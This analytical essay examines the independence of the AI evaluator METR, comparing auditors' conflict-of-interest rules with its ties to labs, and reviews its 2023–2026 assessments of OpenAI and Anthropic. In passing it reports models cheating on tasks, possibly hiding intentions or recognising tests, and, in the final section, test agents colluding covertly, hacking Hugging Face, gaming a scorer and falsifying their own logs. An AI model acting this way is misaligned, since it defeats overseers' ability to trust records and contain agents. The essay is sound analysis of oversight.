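Auditors also have to put their ties in writing. Rule 3526 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American audit firms, requires this before a firm accepts a client and every year afterwards. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, the firm must describe all relationships that may reasonably be thought to bear on its independence, discuss their effects and affirm that it is independent. The firm gives this description to the client's audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit), but not to the public.

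The international accountancy code, which lists five kinds of threat to independence, instead asks accountants to judge how serious a threat is. If a familiarity or self-review threat is serious, they must remove its cause, reduce it with a safeguard such as an extra reviewer, or turn down the work. The code also forbids some ties outright. For example, anyone who was a director or officer of the client during the period under audit cannot join the audit team.

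### How four kinds of tie would fare

The table applies these rules by treating an AI evaluator as an audit firm and the lab as its client. It leaves out the one-year rules for departing auditors and examiners because none of the four ties involves someone leaving for a lab.

| Tie | SEC's specific provisions | SEC's general standard and the accountancy code | Written disclosure under Rule 3526 |
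|---|---|---|---|
| Founder who left a lab years ago | Passes, unless the founder kept shares | Probably passes | Possibly needed |
| Recent hire from a lab | Fails for any period before the move | Depends on the old role and the time since | Needed |
| Friendship with lab staff | Passes, unless the friend is a live-in partner | Fails if the friendship is close enough | Needed if the friend is senior |
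| Evaluator that helped design the policy under review | Fails for some kinds of work done for the lab | Serious self-review threat if the help was specific | Needed |

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, would have little trouble with the provision on former employees. She left OpenAI before she built her evaluations team, so a review of OpenAI's current models covers a period after she worked there. Any OpenAI shares she held would be a problem, because the SEC's rule disqualifies a firm if anyone on the audit team, or anyone supervising it, has a direct investment in the client, no matter when they acquired it.

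Scientific publishing also limits how long a past job matters. As Bak-Coleman points out, the journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. If Barnes left OpenAI before November 2022, as the start of her evaluations work suggests, she would not have to disclose the job in a paper submitted in November 2026. Both professions would therefore treat her time at OpenAI, which gives METR its reputation as an insiders' organisation, as too old to matter.

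Recent hires are harder to clear under these rules. Bak-Coleman's example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR around September 2025. METR credits him under "Evaluations and infrastructure" in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026 and examined OpenAI and three other companies. The SEC's provision would probably let him take part, since he had left OpenAI before the period under review. The one-year limit in the federal ethics rules would still have applied, so he might have needed permission to work on OpenAI's part of the report. A 48-month rule would have required him to disclose his OpenAI job, which doesn't appear in the report's conflict-of-interest checklist.

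The SEC's provision also fits AI evaluation poorly. A company's accounts cover a fixed year, so it is clear which ones a former employee helped produce. An AI model or monitoring system may contain years of work by people who have since left. Suppose an engineer builds a monitor at a lab in 2025, joins an evaluator in January 2026, and tests the monitor in March. The period under review began after the engineer left the lab, but the engineer is still checking their own work. An accountant in the same position would be judged under the general standard and would probably fail it.

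### Friendship and the accountant's standard

Gyges writes that an accountant "would generally be considered conflicted if they had lived with or dated" the people under audit. The claim is right about a current live-in partner, whom the SEC treats like a spouse. The SEC's specific provisions don't mention former partners, former housemates or friends, so those ties come under its general standard.

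The SEC has applied that standard to friendships. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle charges over two of its audit partners. One was close friends with a client's finance chief. They stayed overnight at each other's homes and travelled together with their families, and the partner ran up more than $100,000 in travel and entertainment expenses. The other was in a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer. The SEC had regulated auditors for decades before bringing these cases, its first about close personal relationships between auditors and clients, which suggests that it pursues only extreme ones.

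The "strong social ties" that METR discloses between some of its staff and lab employees could be anything from regular lunches to friendships as close as these. An accountant who sometimes had dinner with a client's junior bookkeeper would probably keep the job, but one who spent holidays with the finance chief would not. Gyges may therefore be right about particular people at METR, but the public evidence isn't detailed enough to show it.

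The remedy would also usually be narrower than the one Gyges describes. An audit firm that discovers a problem friendship in time takes the auditor off the team and keeps the client. METR could do the same with an evaluator whose close friend runs the team under review. This is harder when a manager has the friendship. Gyges adds that the people who control an accountant's career must not have such a history with the client's management either, and the SEC's treatment of supervisors supports this. An audit firm with thousands of employees can assign another supervisor, but METR's staff of about 35 all ultimately answer to the same chief executive, so a disqualifying tie at that level would disqualify the whole organisation.

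The two marriages mentioned earlier are easier to judge than the friendships. Holden Karnofsky's wife is president of Anthropic, a position covered by the SEC's rule. If Karnofsky had worked on or supervised a METR assessment of Anthropic, METR would not have been independent under that rule. He was an unpaid adviser, and whether the rule would have covered him depends on what he advised METR about. From the date Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, the rule would likewise bar his spouse from auditing OpenAI. If the Hugging Face investigation ended before then, as METR says, it complies with that specific provision.

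### Reviewing a policy one helped to write

METR helped invent responsible scaling policies, and it now reviews how Anthropic manages risk. Publishing a general idea creates little difficulty under the accountants' rules. Accountants regularly comment on proposed accounting standards and then audit companies that follow them.

Helping one company apply the idea is more serious. When Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023, it thanked METR, then still part of ARC, for expertise that helped develop the policy's commitments, particularly the tests for autonomous capabilities. An audit firm can't design a client's financial reporting system and then audit the figures it produces. METR would face a clear self-review threat if it judged those same tests today.

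This tie has also weakened, because Anthropic has rewritten its policy since 2023. METR could more credibly check whether Anthropic's monitoring works than judge whether the basic approach of scaling policies is sound. A second evaluator with no stake in that approach could judge its soundness.

### Looking for a job at the company under review

The clearest failure is the case of the METR evaluator who was in talks about a job with Anthropic while assessing it. The American accountants' code requires auditors who start discussing a job with a client to tell their firm promptly and stop working on the audit until the talks end. It is generally a crime for federal officials, including bank examiners at federal agencies, to work on a matter that affects the finances of a company they are negotiating with for a job.

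METR disclosed the talks, but in these professions public disclosure isn't enough, and the evaluator would have had to step aside. The strictness makes sense given the credit rating analysts who inflated the ratings of their future employers. The rule is also easy to apply because job talks, unlike most friendships, have a beginning and an end.

### Rules written for AI evaluators

Evaluators' own rules focus on money and control. METR's conflict-of-interest policy uses a reasonable-outsider standard that closely resembles the SEC's reasonable-investor standard. METR evidently doesn't treat a past job at a lab as disqualifying, since a former OpenAI employee founded METR and Cunningham worked on a report about OpenAI soon after leaving the company.

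METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, which has a standard called AEF-1. Evaluators meet it partly by completing a checklist. One question is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator could truthfully answer no even if a staff member had left the provider last week or had an unsigned job offer from it.

Bak-Coleman finds this gap remarkable because every other conflict-of-interest policy he has read covers recent ties. He also complains that almost all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI and about a third are self-citations, although medicine and other fields have studied conflicts of interest for decades. He notes that the medical journal editors' policy is about a page long.

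AEF-1 does have a broader requirement, that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". This could cover a recent job, much as the SEC's general standard covers ties that its specific provisions miss. But the SEC can fine an accounting firm that reads the general standard too generously, whereas evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves. METR's disclosure of the job talks suggests that the broad requirement sometimes works, but the earlier checklist didn't mention Cunningham's old job, which suggests that a specific question about recent employment would work better.

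More than 100 people signed the Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and a member of METR's policy staff. They want embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate conflicts. At a minimum, the evaluators should not:

- belong to a frontier lab or have one govern them
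- do other significant commercial business with a lab
- accept any payment or reward that depends on their findings.

The signatories don't mention past employment, friendship or future jobs, but they address dependence on the lab more directly than most accountants' rules do. They call for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. The donations METR receives partly meet the funding condition. Its free use of the labs' models is harder to classify, because a gift of tokens isn't clearly commercial business.

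The people who write these standards have an interest in leaving out past employment. Bak-Coleman's account of the Forum describes Guidelight, an evaluator whose chief executive and co-founder, Page Hedley, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. A strict rule on former lab staff could disqualify leaders of the Forum's members. The omission may still be justified, but this conflict of interest is a reason for someone outside the field to review the standard.

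Anthropic's own criteria for the evaluators it lets in are that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. A former employee who has sold their shares would qualify. The operational criterion is harder for METR to meet, because its embedded staff use Anthropic's offices, equipment and systems.

Lawmakers have so far used the word "independent" without settling what it means for a former lab employee. Illinois's SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on how to define those qualifications and that independence, and has published a report on it, the European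 Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. The attorney general would consider each applicant's independence from the AI industry and its staff's qualifications. A founder's past work in the industry could count against an applicant, but it wouldn't automatically disqualify the applicant.

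### Whether to exclude people from the labs

Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI governance research centre GovAI, oppose excluding everyone with past connections to a frontier lab. They think this would probably be "both impractical and undesirable" because so few people have the relevant expertise. Two of them, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, also signed the Forum's letter, so the paper and the letter are not wholly separate endorsements of the same approach.

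They are right about a blanket exclusion, but hardly any profession has one. Auditors may come from companies they later audit, and bank examiners may come from banks. The SEC even moved away from broad bans in 2000, when it reduced the range of relatives and former colleagues whose jobs at a client compromise an audit firm's independence. The remaining question is which narrower restrictions are practical in a small field. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several, including registers of conflicts of interest, rotation of auditors and cooling-off periods.

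A waiting period for new hires would take few people off any one assessment if it applied only to assessments of their former employer. Suppose METR has 25 technical staff, of whom two came from Anthropic and three from other labs within the past year. Barring all five from every assessment would remove a fifth of the team. Barring the two from assessments of Anthropic would leave 23 people for that work, and the two could examine OpenAI or Google that year. They might be biased against a competitor of their former employer, or tempted to go easy on a company that might hire them next, but they wouldn't be judging old colleagues or their own recent work.

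A waiting period for staff who leave to join a lab has greater drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues warn that it would limit evaluators' careers and make recruitment harder. If AI evaluators copied the audit rule, which stops the firm from working for the client, a lab could get rid of a tough evaluator by hiring one of its senior people. The bank examiners' version avoids this because only the person who leaves has to wait. METR now has much more money, so it could make the wait easier to accept by paying people for part of it.

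Rotation would be the hardest rule to carry out. American audit firms must change the lead partner on a client after five years. METR has been a separate organisation only since December 2023, so a five-year limit would not yet have affected anyone there. But an embedded evaluator could make close friends at a lab within months. Under a much shorter limit, evaluators would keep having to leave just after learning how the lab's systems work.

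The SEC's rule exempts audit firms with fewer than five public-company clients and fewer than ten partners from rotating partners, provided that the oversight board reviews the audits in question at least every three years. Charnock and colleagues suggest something similar for evaluators who are short of staff, in which staff who don't work inside the lab periodically review the embedded team's findings. These reviewers would still share an employer and perhaps some friends with the team, so reviewers from another organisation would be a stronger safeguard.

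A register of conflicts is the cheapest proposal and would supply the details about friendships that METR's disclosures leave out. Publishing every detail would invade people's privacy, so an evaluator could show the full register to an outside reviewer and publish only the resulting decisions. The experiments on disclosure suggest that a list alone would not make anyone less biased, so someone other than the evaluator concerned would have to use it to decide who works on what.

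When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, Bak-Coleman explains, a panel member with ties to a relevant company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected. This applies even if the company is a competitor of the one whose product is under discussion. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a similar arrangement, in which recent lab employees do narrow technical work while someone else leads the audit.

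## What METR wrote when it reviewed models and company reports, 2023 to May 2026

The rules of other professions show only which of METR's ties ought to cause concern. METR's reviews are better evidence of whether those ties have changed anything it published. The useful facts about each review are what METR could see, who could block or alter the text, what METR criticised, and what the company changed as a result. METR did nearly all the work described here from outside the companies' offices.

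### The first tests and METR's 2024 disclaimer

METR's staff, then part of ARC, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in an informal pilot that METR dates to March 2023. OpenAI gave them several versions of GPT-4, but not the one it released. They also couldn't fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on particular tasks, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. OpenAI acknowledged that the released version was better in ways that mattered, such as handling longer texts. It wrote that ARC would need to test that version, with fine-tuning, to reliably judge its dangerous abilities.

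METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. No one formally expected its findings to affect release decisions. In 2024, METR disclaimed the role of auditor and added that it had lacked the access to properly evaluate either model. That statement made its best-known work look less important and took away a reassurance that both labs might have liked to use.

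An Anthropic employee later cited the disclaimer in an online discussion as evidence that no outside organisation could yet audit a lab. Someone replied that METR had complained about its access, not its ability, and that Anthropic could show METR its models before release and let it publish its findings.

Beth Barnes partly agreed with the employee. METR was short of staff and couldn't promise every leading lab a thorough evaluation at short notice. But she thought the labs' reluctance to share was the bigger obstacle, especially for work that takes little of METR's time, such as commenting on a draft safety policy or having one METR employee observe a lab from inside. She wrote that it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic wanted more outside evaluation but could find nobody useful to do it.

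Barnes was publicly contradicting an employee of a lab whose cooperation METR needed, and a timid evaluator would have avoided doing that. She also had a reason to blame limited access, since METR wanted more of it. METR's list of evaluations fits her account fairly well. It shows none between March 2023 and August 2024, then seven in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic by April 2025. METR also raised much more money over the same period, so access may not explain the whole increase.

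### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5

In August 2025, METR published an evaluation of whether GPT-5, or a somewhat better successor, could speed up AI research enormously or keep itself running outside human control. Its main measure was the model's time horizon, which was 2 hours 17 minutes. This means GPT-5 succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR concluded that small further improvements were unlikely to make either danger real.

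A test score can mislead if the model underperforms on purpose, or if the company has tools that make the model much more capable. METR therefore asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" about how it had trained GPT-5 and what its staff had seen. METR told its supporters in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers had made it more confident in its results. METR also used an AI system to read GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose and caught many cases of it cheating on tasks.

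OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, later listed what METR had removed: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent OpenAI. Sato wrote that the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. Readers can't check that, and the missing checklist details concerned evidence METR relied on.

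METR published more about these assurances in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model. OpenAI told METR, among other things, that:

- it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities
- it had not trained the model directly to hide bad intentions in its reasoning
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results
- it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically.

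METR wrote that it had assumed these statements from OpenAI were true without independently verifying them. Its finding of low risk therefore depended partly on OpenAI's honesty and on how well OpenAI knew its own model. An evaluator founded by professors would have had to rely on the same answers unless it had a way to check them. However, an evaluator whose founders have friends at a company might believe that company's assurances more easily.

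METR also had very little time. It received a first version of the model on 4 November and OpenAI's most important answers on the 10th. On the 12th, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft on the 14th. The results in the published report came from after the warning, except where the report clearly referred to an earlier version, so METR had about two days to collect enough of them for a draft.

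METR estimated the new model's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. It also showed how its own choices affected this estimate. For example, it had counted 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, and counting them as successes would have raised the estimate to about 3 hours 50 minutes. METR then extrapolated past trends to a pessimistic upper limit of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. Outsiders can check such a forecast against later models, which they can't do with a bare statement that the risk is low.

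METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report only for confidential material. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. OpenAI kept this kind of control the following year, when its communications and legal team had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

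### Seventeen recommendations on gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It asked METR and other outsiders to criticise the method.

OpenAI limited METR's recommendations to additional tests and better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise, so the review is not evidence for or against the release, the decision that mattered most to the public.

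METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. METR reported that OpenAI indicated it had adopted nine, but METR's table adds up to eight: five of seven suggestions for bringing out the model's abilities, two of six for extra tests, and one of three requests for other information. The table does not count the only suggestion on safeguards, which was low-priority, as adopted.

The difference probably comes from the most important dispute in the review. METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model's abilities count as "High", the level at which OpenAI considers them seriously dangerous. In the appendix to its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI said it had implemented this recommendation. METR disagreed, saying OpenAI had not published clear criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it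 didn't share them, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them.

METR counted the other five urgent recommendations as implemented, which was generous in one case. It had asked for plots of how performance improved with more computation in both biology and cybersecurity, but by its own account OpenAI supplied them for only one evaluation. OpenAI also explained only three rejections in its appendix, although its count of METR's recommendations implied eight. It may have combined some of them or explained the rest privately.

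Before publication, OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between its published paper and an earlier confidential draft. The comparison concerned the criteria, which were the subject of METR's main unresolved complaint. METR removed it, disclosed the removal in a footnote and kept the complaint. Readers therefore learned METR's opinion but lost some of the evidence for it. OpenAI's control of the text slightly lowered the reporting probability discussed earlier, even though METR was willing to criticise.

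### Anthropic's first sabotage report

Anthropic wrote its own argument that its models were safe enough and asked METR to look for weaknesses in it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe.

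One of the Anthropic report's four main authors was Holden Karnofsky, METR's former adviser and the husband of Anthropic's president. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process at length but doesn't mention this tie. It does disclose that a few METR staff had commented informally on earlier drafts of the report, which an accountant would treat as a mild self-review threat.

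METR saw Anthropic's unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, and data from earlier tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. Labs read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and a model penalised for revealing a bad intention may learn to hide the intention without giving it up.

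Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is the clearest example in these reviews of METR uncovering a problem that the company had missed. Asking the question required a good understanding of how labs train models, which supports the case for technical expertise, but METR doesn't say who thought of the question or whether that person had ever worked at a lab.

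METR also tried to check the answers with Anthropic's employees. Anthropic asked for volunteers who hadn't seen the company's responses, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account didn't differ substantially from the company's. A single interview is weak verification. When METR's staff announced the review, they acknowledged that they had relied on Anthropic's good faith for many claims, and they thought a developer could have gamed the process if it wanted to.

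METR agreed that the risk was low but had three significant criticisms of the argument. It thought the model might have learned to hide bad intentions without ever writing them down. It thought Anthropic was too confident that the model hadn't recognised its safety tests as tests. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the training data of future models.

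An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic then revised its report, and the published review listed three significant and nine minor issues. METR gives the earlier totals in a footnote but didn't publish the earlier version, so readers can't see every problem that Anthropic fixed. Anthropic again had a right of publication review but requested no changes.

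### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

METR handled the next review more openly. On 11 February 2026, Anthropic sent it a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR published a review of each version on 12 March. METR (2026) advised readers to use the first review, which shows what METR thought before Anthropic responded.

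METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists eight significant and 15 minor issues in the original version. METR again accepted the main conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it rated itself "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four central claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

METR's own evidence supported this doubt. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs. The cheating wasn't dangerous, but METR reasoned that if Anthropic's tests had missed some misbehaviour, they might have missed other kinds too.

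Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR published this and added that it now thought unnoticed errors in other experiments were slightly more likely. It was more lenient about the five passages that Anthropic had redacted. METR called the "intellectual property" label appropriate for four of them, while noting that one of those four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive.

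Anthropic's revisions removed two of the significant issues and six of the minor ones. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised version, METR raised its rating of one central claim from "mostly agree" to "agree" but kept both of its major objections. These were that the safety tests might not catch a model that recognised them, and that Anthropic had little evidence on the upper limit of the model's abilities.

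For this review, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication as well as a right to redact. It didn't use the veto, and METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR said it wanted future agreements to drop the veto. Anthropic had let METR announce that the review was under way, which gave the company a reason not to block it, because people would have noticed if nothing appeared.

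### When METR rejected the evidence but accepted the conclusion

METR's most critical review, published on 8 May 2026, examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that part, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

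METR found serious problems with this survey. The lowest likelihood employees could choose was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 per cent, so they couldn't say they thought the chance was tiny. The title and wording suggested that Anthropic expected to rule the danger out. Five of the 16 employees first gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify what they meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these follow-ups, but it had seen only summaries of them.

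Anthropic reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR learned this from Anthropic and said in its original review that Anthropic had miscounted the missing answer as a no. METR had repeated the error in March, when it first discussed the survey and wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It corrected the error after a closer examination.

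METR also argued that ruling out full automation wasn't enough, because a model that ran every experiment while people only chose the direction could still greatly accelerate AI development. It also criticised Anthropic for using AI research as an early indicator for other sciences without giving an explicit argument.

METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR "would likely disagree" with the claim. METR agreed with it because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of use without credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field of research.

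METR can consistently agree with the conclusion while criticizing the method, because a bad method can still lead to a correct conclusion. A headline that says METR agreed may leave out the criticism, so METR put both together in the summary.

Months of public use are reasonable evidence that a model can't automate research, because someone would probably have noticed if it could. METR had also cited weeks of public use without major incidents in its March review of sabotage risk. The evidence is weaker there, because a model that successfully hid its aims would cause no visible incidents. In both cases the evidence came after release, so it could help the public understand the risk but couldn't have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

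METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an update of the May review, leaves out one significant and one minor issue that METR expected Anthropic to fix. Anthropic again had a general veto and didn't use it. It also made no redactions, so METR published its unflattering verdict in full.

### How METR made the Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, covered four companies and wasn't tied to any model release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, those models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored their AI agents.

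METR combined this with its own tests, earlier incidents and a METR researcher's work inside Anthropic. It organised the evidence around whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to act without permission. METR still had to take the companies' word for some of the evidence, such as their statements that they hadn't intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look readable.

Next, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

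METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, but the companies kept a good deal of control. They could withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell whether other companies started and left. METR said that companies had removed some interesting details supporting its main claims, and that it mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

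METR found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started acting without permission on a small scale, but could not have withstood a determined effort to stop them. It expected this danger to grow substantially within months. This conclusion was more worrying than any in its earlier reviews, and METR published it without needing the companies' consent. The finding covered four companies together, which makes it less embarrassing for each of them than the same finding about one.

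METR later told its supporters that the report was the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. METR has an interest in that judgement, although few outsiders could have made a comparable assessment without the same access.

### What METR's agreement is worth

The three reviews of Anthropic's reports are the easiest to compare because METR rated individual claims in each. The table uses the only published version from October 2025, the review of the original report from March 2026, and the updated version from May 2026. A claim counts as flawed if METR found a significant problem with its evidence or reasoning.

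| Review | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Flawed claims | Significant issues, before and after Anthropic's changes | Minor issues, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 16 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
| March 2026 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 8 of 15 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 5 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 |

METR agreed or mostly agreed with 34 of the 36 claims and disagreed with none, but it found a significant flaw in 16 of the 36. The share of claims with a significant flaw rose from about a third in October to more than half in the later reviews. METR may have become stricter, or Anthropic may have found it harder to show that more capable models were safe. The October figures look better partly because METR rated a report that Anthropic had already revised.

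Anthropic resolved at least 19 issues across the first two reports, and METR expected it to resolve two more in the third. Many of these changes improved an explanation or qualified a claim. OpenAI made more practical changes to its gpt-oss experiments, including new training data and another biology test. METR doesn't report that any company delayed or cancelled a release because of its criticism. METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10 per cent of use to nearly all of it, which would take more resources than revising a report's text.

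METR's agreement on the main conclusions is poor evidence that it is lenient. Suppose that companies' claims of very low risk are right 95 per cent of the time. A strict evaluator that accepts every true claim and rejects nine in ten false ones would still agree three times in a row about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for an evaluator that never objects. Someone who initially thought METR was equally likely to be either kind of evaluator should, after three agreements, raise the probability that it never objects from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent.

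The agreements are equally poor evidence that METR is accurate. If each of three models had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which nobody would call very low, there would be an 86 per cent chance that none of them did. METR and Anthropic could therefore both have been wrong about the risk without a catastrophe to reveal it. They might also have agreed because they made the same mistake, which is more likely if they share assumptions.

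METR's criticisms are more informative than its verdicts. It wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, publicly corrected the company's count of a survey, and did not accept that OpenAI's criteria were clear. An evaluator that wanted only to please these companies would not have done so. METR's conduct was weaker when it relied on unverified assurances, occasionally scored generously, and accepted contracts that let companies block or edit what it wrote.

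## What happened when METR worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

For most of its reviews, METR had to rely on documents and answers that the companies chose to send. In 2026 it began sending people into the companies' offices. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to METR (2026). METR then sent larger teams to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the work of those teams was more contentious.

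### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate what the agents had done and why. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days in OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August.

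METR got the extra days because it complained about the data. On the first visit, the investigators worked with transcripts that OpenAI had selected. These recorded what each agent did and how it reasoned. The investigators asked how OpenAI had made the selection, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 August to find out. It had searched for signs of the break-in, which produced about 285 transcripts but could miss agents that had helped in less obvious ways. After METR noted this gap in its second draft, OpenAI invited the team back again and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a particular message board.

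This made a difference to the report. Until the third visit, for instance, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was a stage of some project, when it was actually part of an agent's name. If METR had left after two days, it would have published a less complete account and might have misunderstood one of the main participants.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages in a shared software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had tasks that a mistake had made impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they joined mainly to learn how the scoring program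 worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

METR also found that agents had extensively researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The ones METR noticed were small tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed more convincing ones, which matters to every evaluator that relies on such records.

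The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. The transcripts were so long that the team delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement it described as often unreliable. It relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for this reading, one of the models that had taken part in the incident.

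METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in those six days. A handful of investigations that size would add up to the millions of dollars Gyges estimated, though METR used these tokens for inspection rather than for its general research.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, whether the agents had concealed their actions, and whether they had collaborated. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was a sensible question, but the answer could move some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.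 METR could therefore say little about the people responsible for the agents.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

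METR also edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's feedback. After evaluating OpenAI's models in 2025, METR had said the company's review did not change its tone. As OpenAI gave METR closer access, it seems to have gained more influence over how METR presented its findings.

METR gave part of the reason in a footnote. It acknowledged, as it had in its Frontier Risk Report, that its need for good relations with companies had affected some of its decisions, in this case during drafting, editing and redaction. This time the investigators also worried that they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident, but they stood by their substantive claims.

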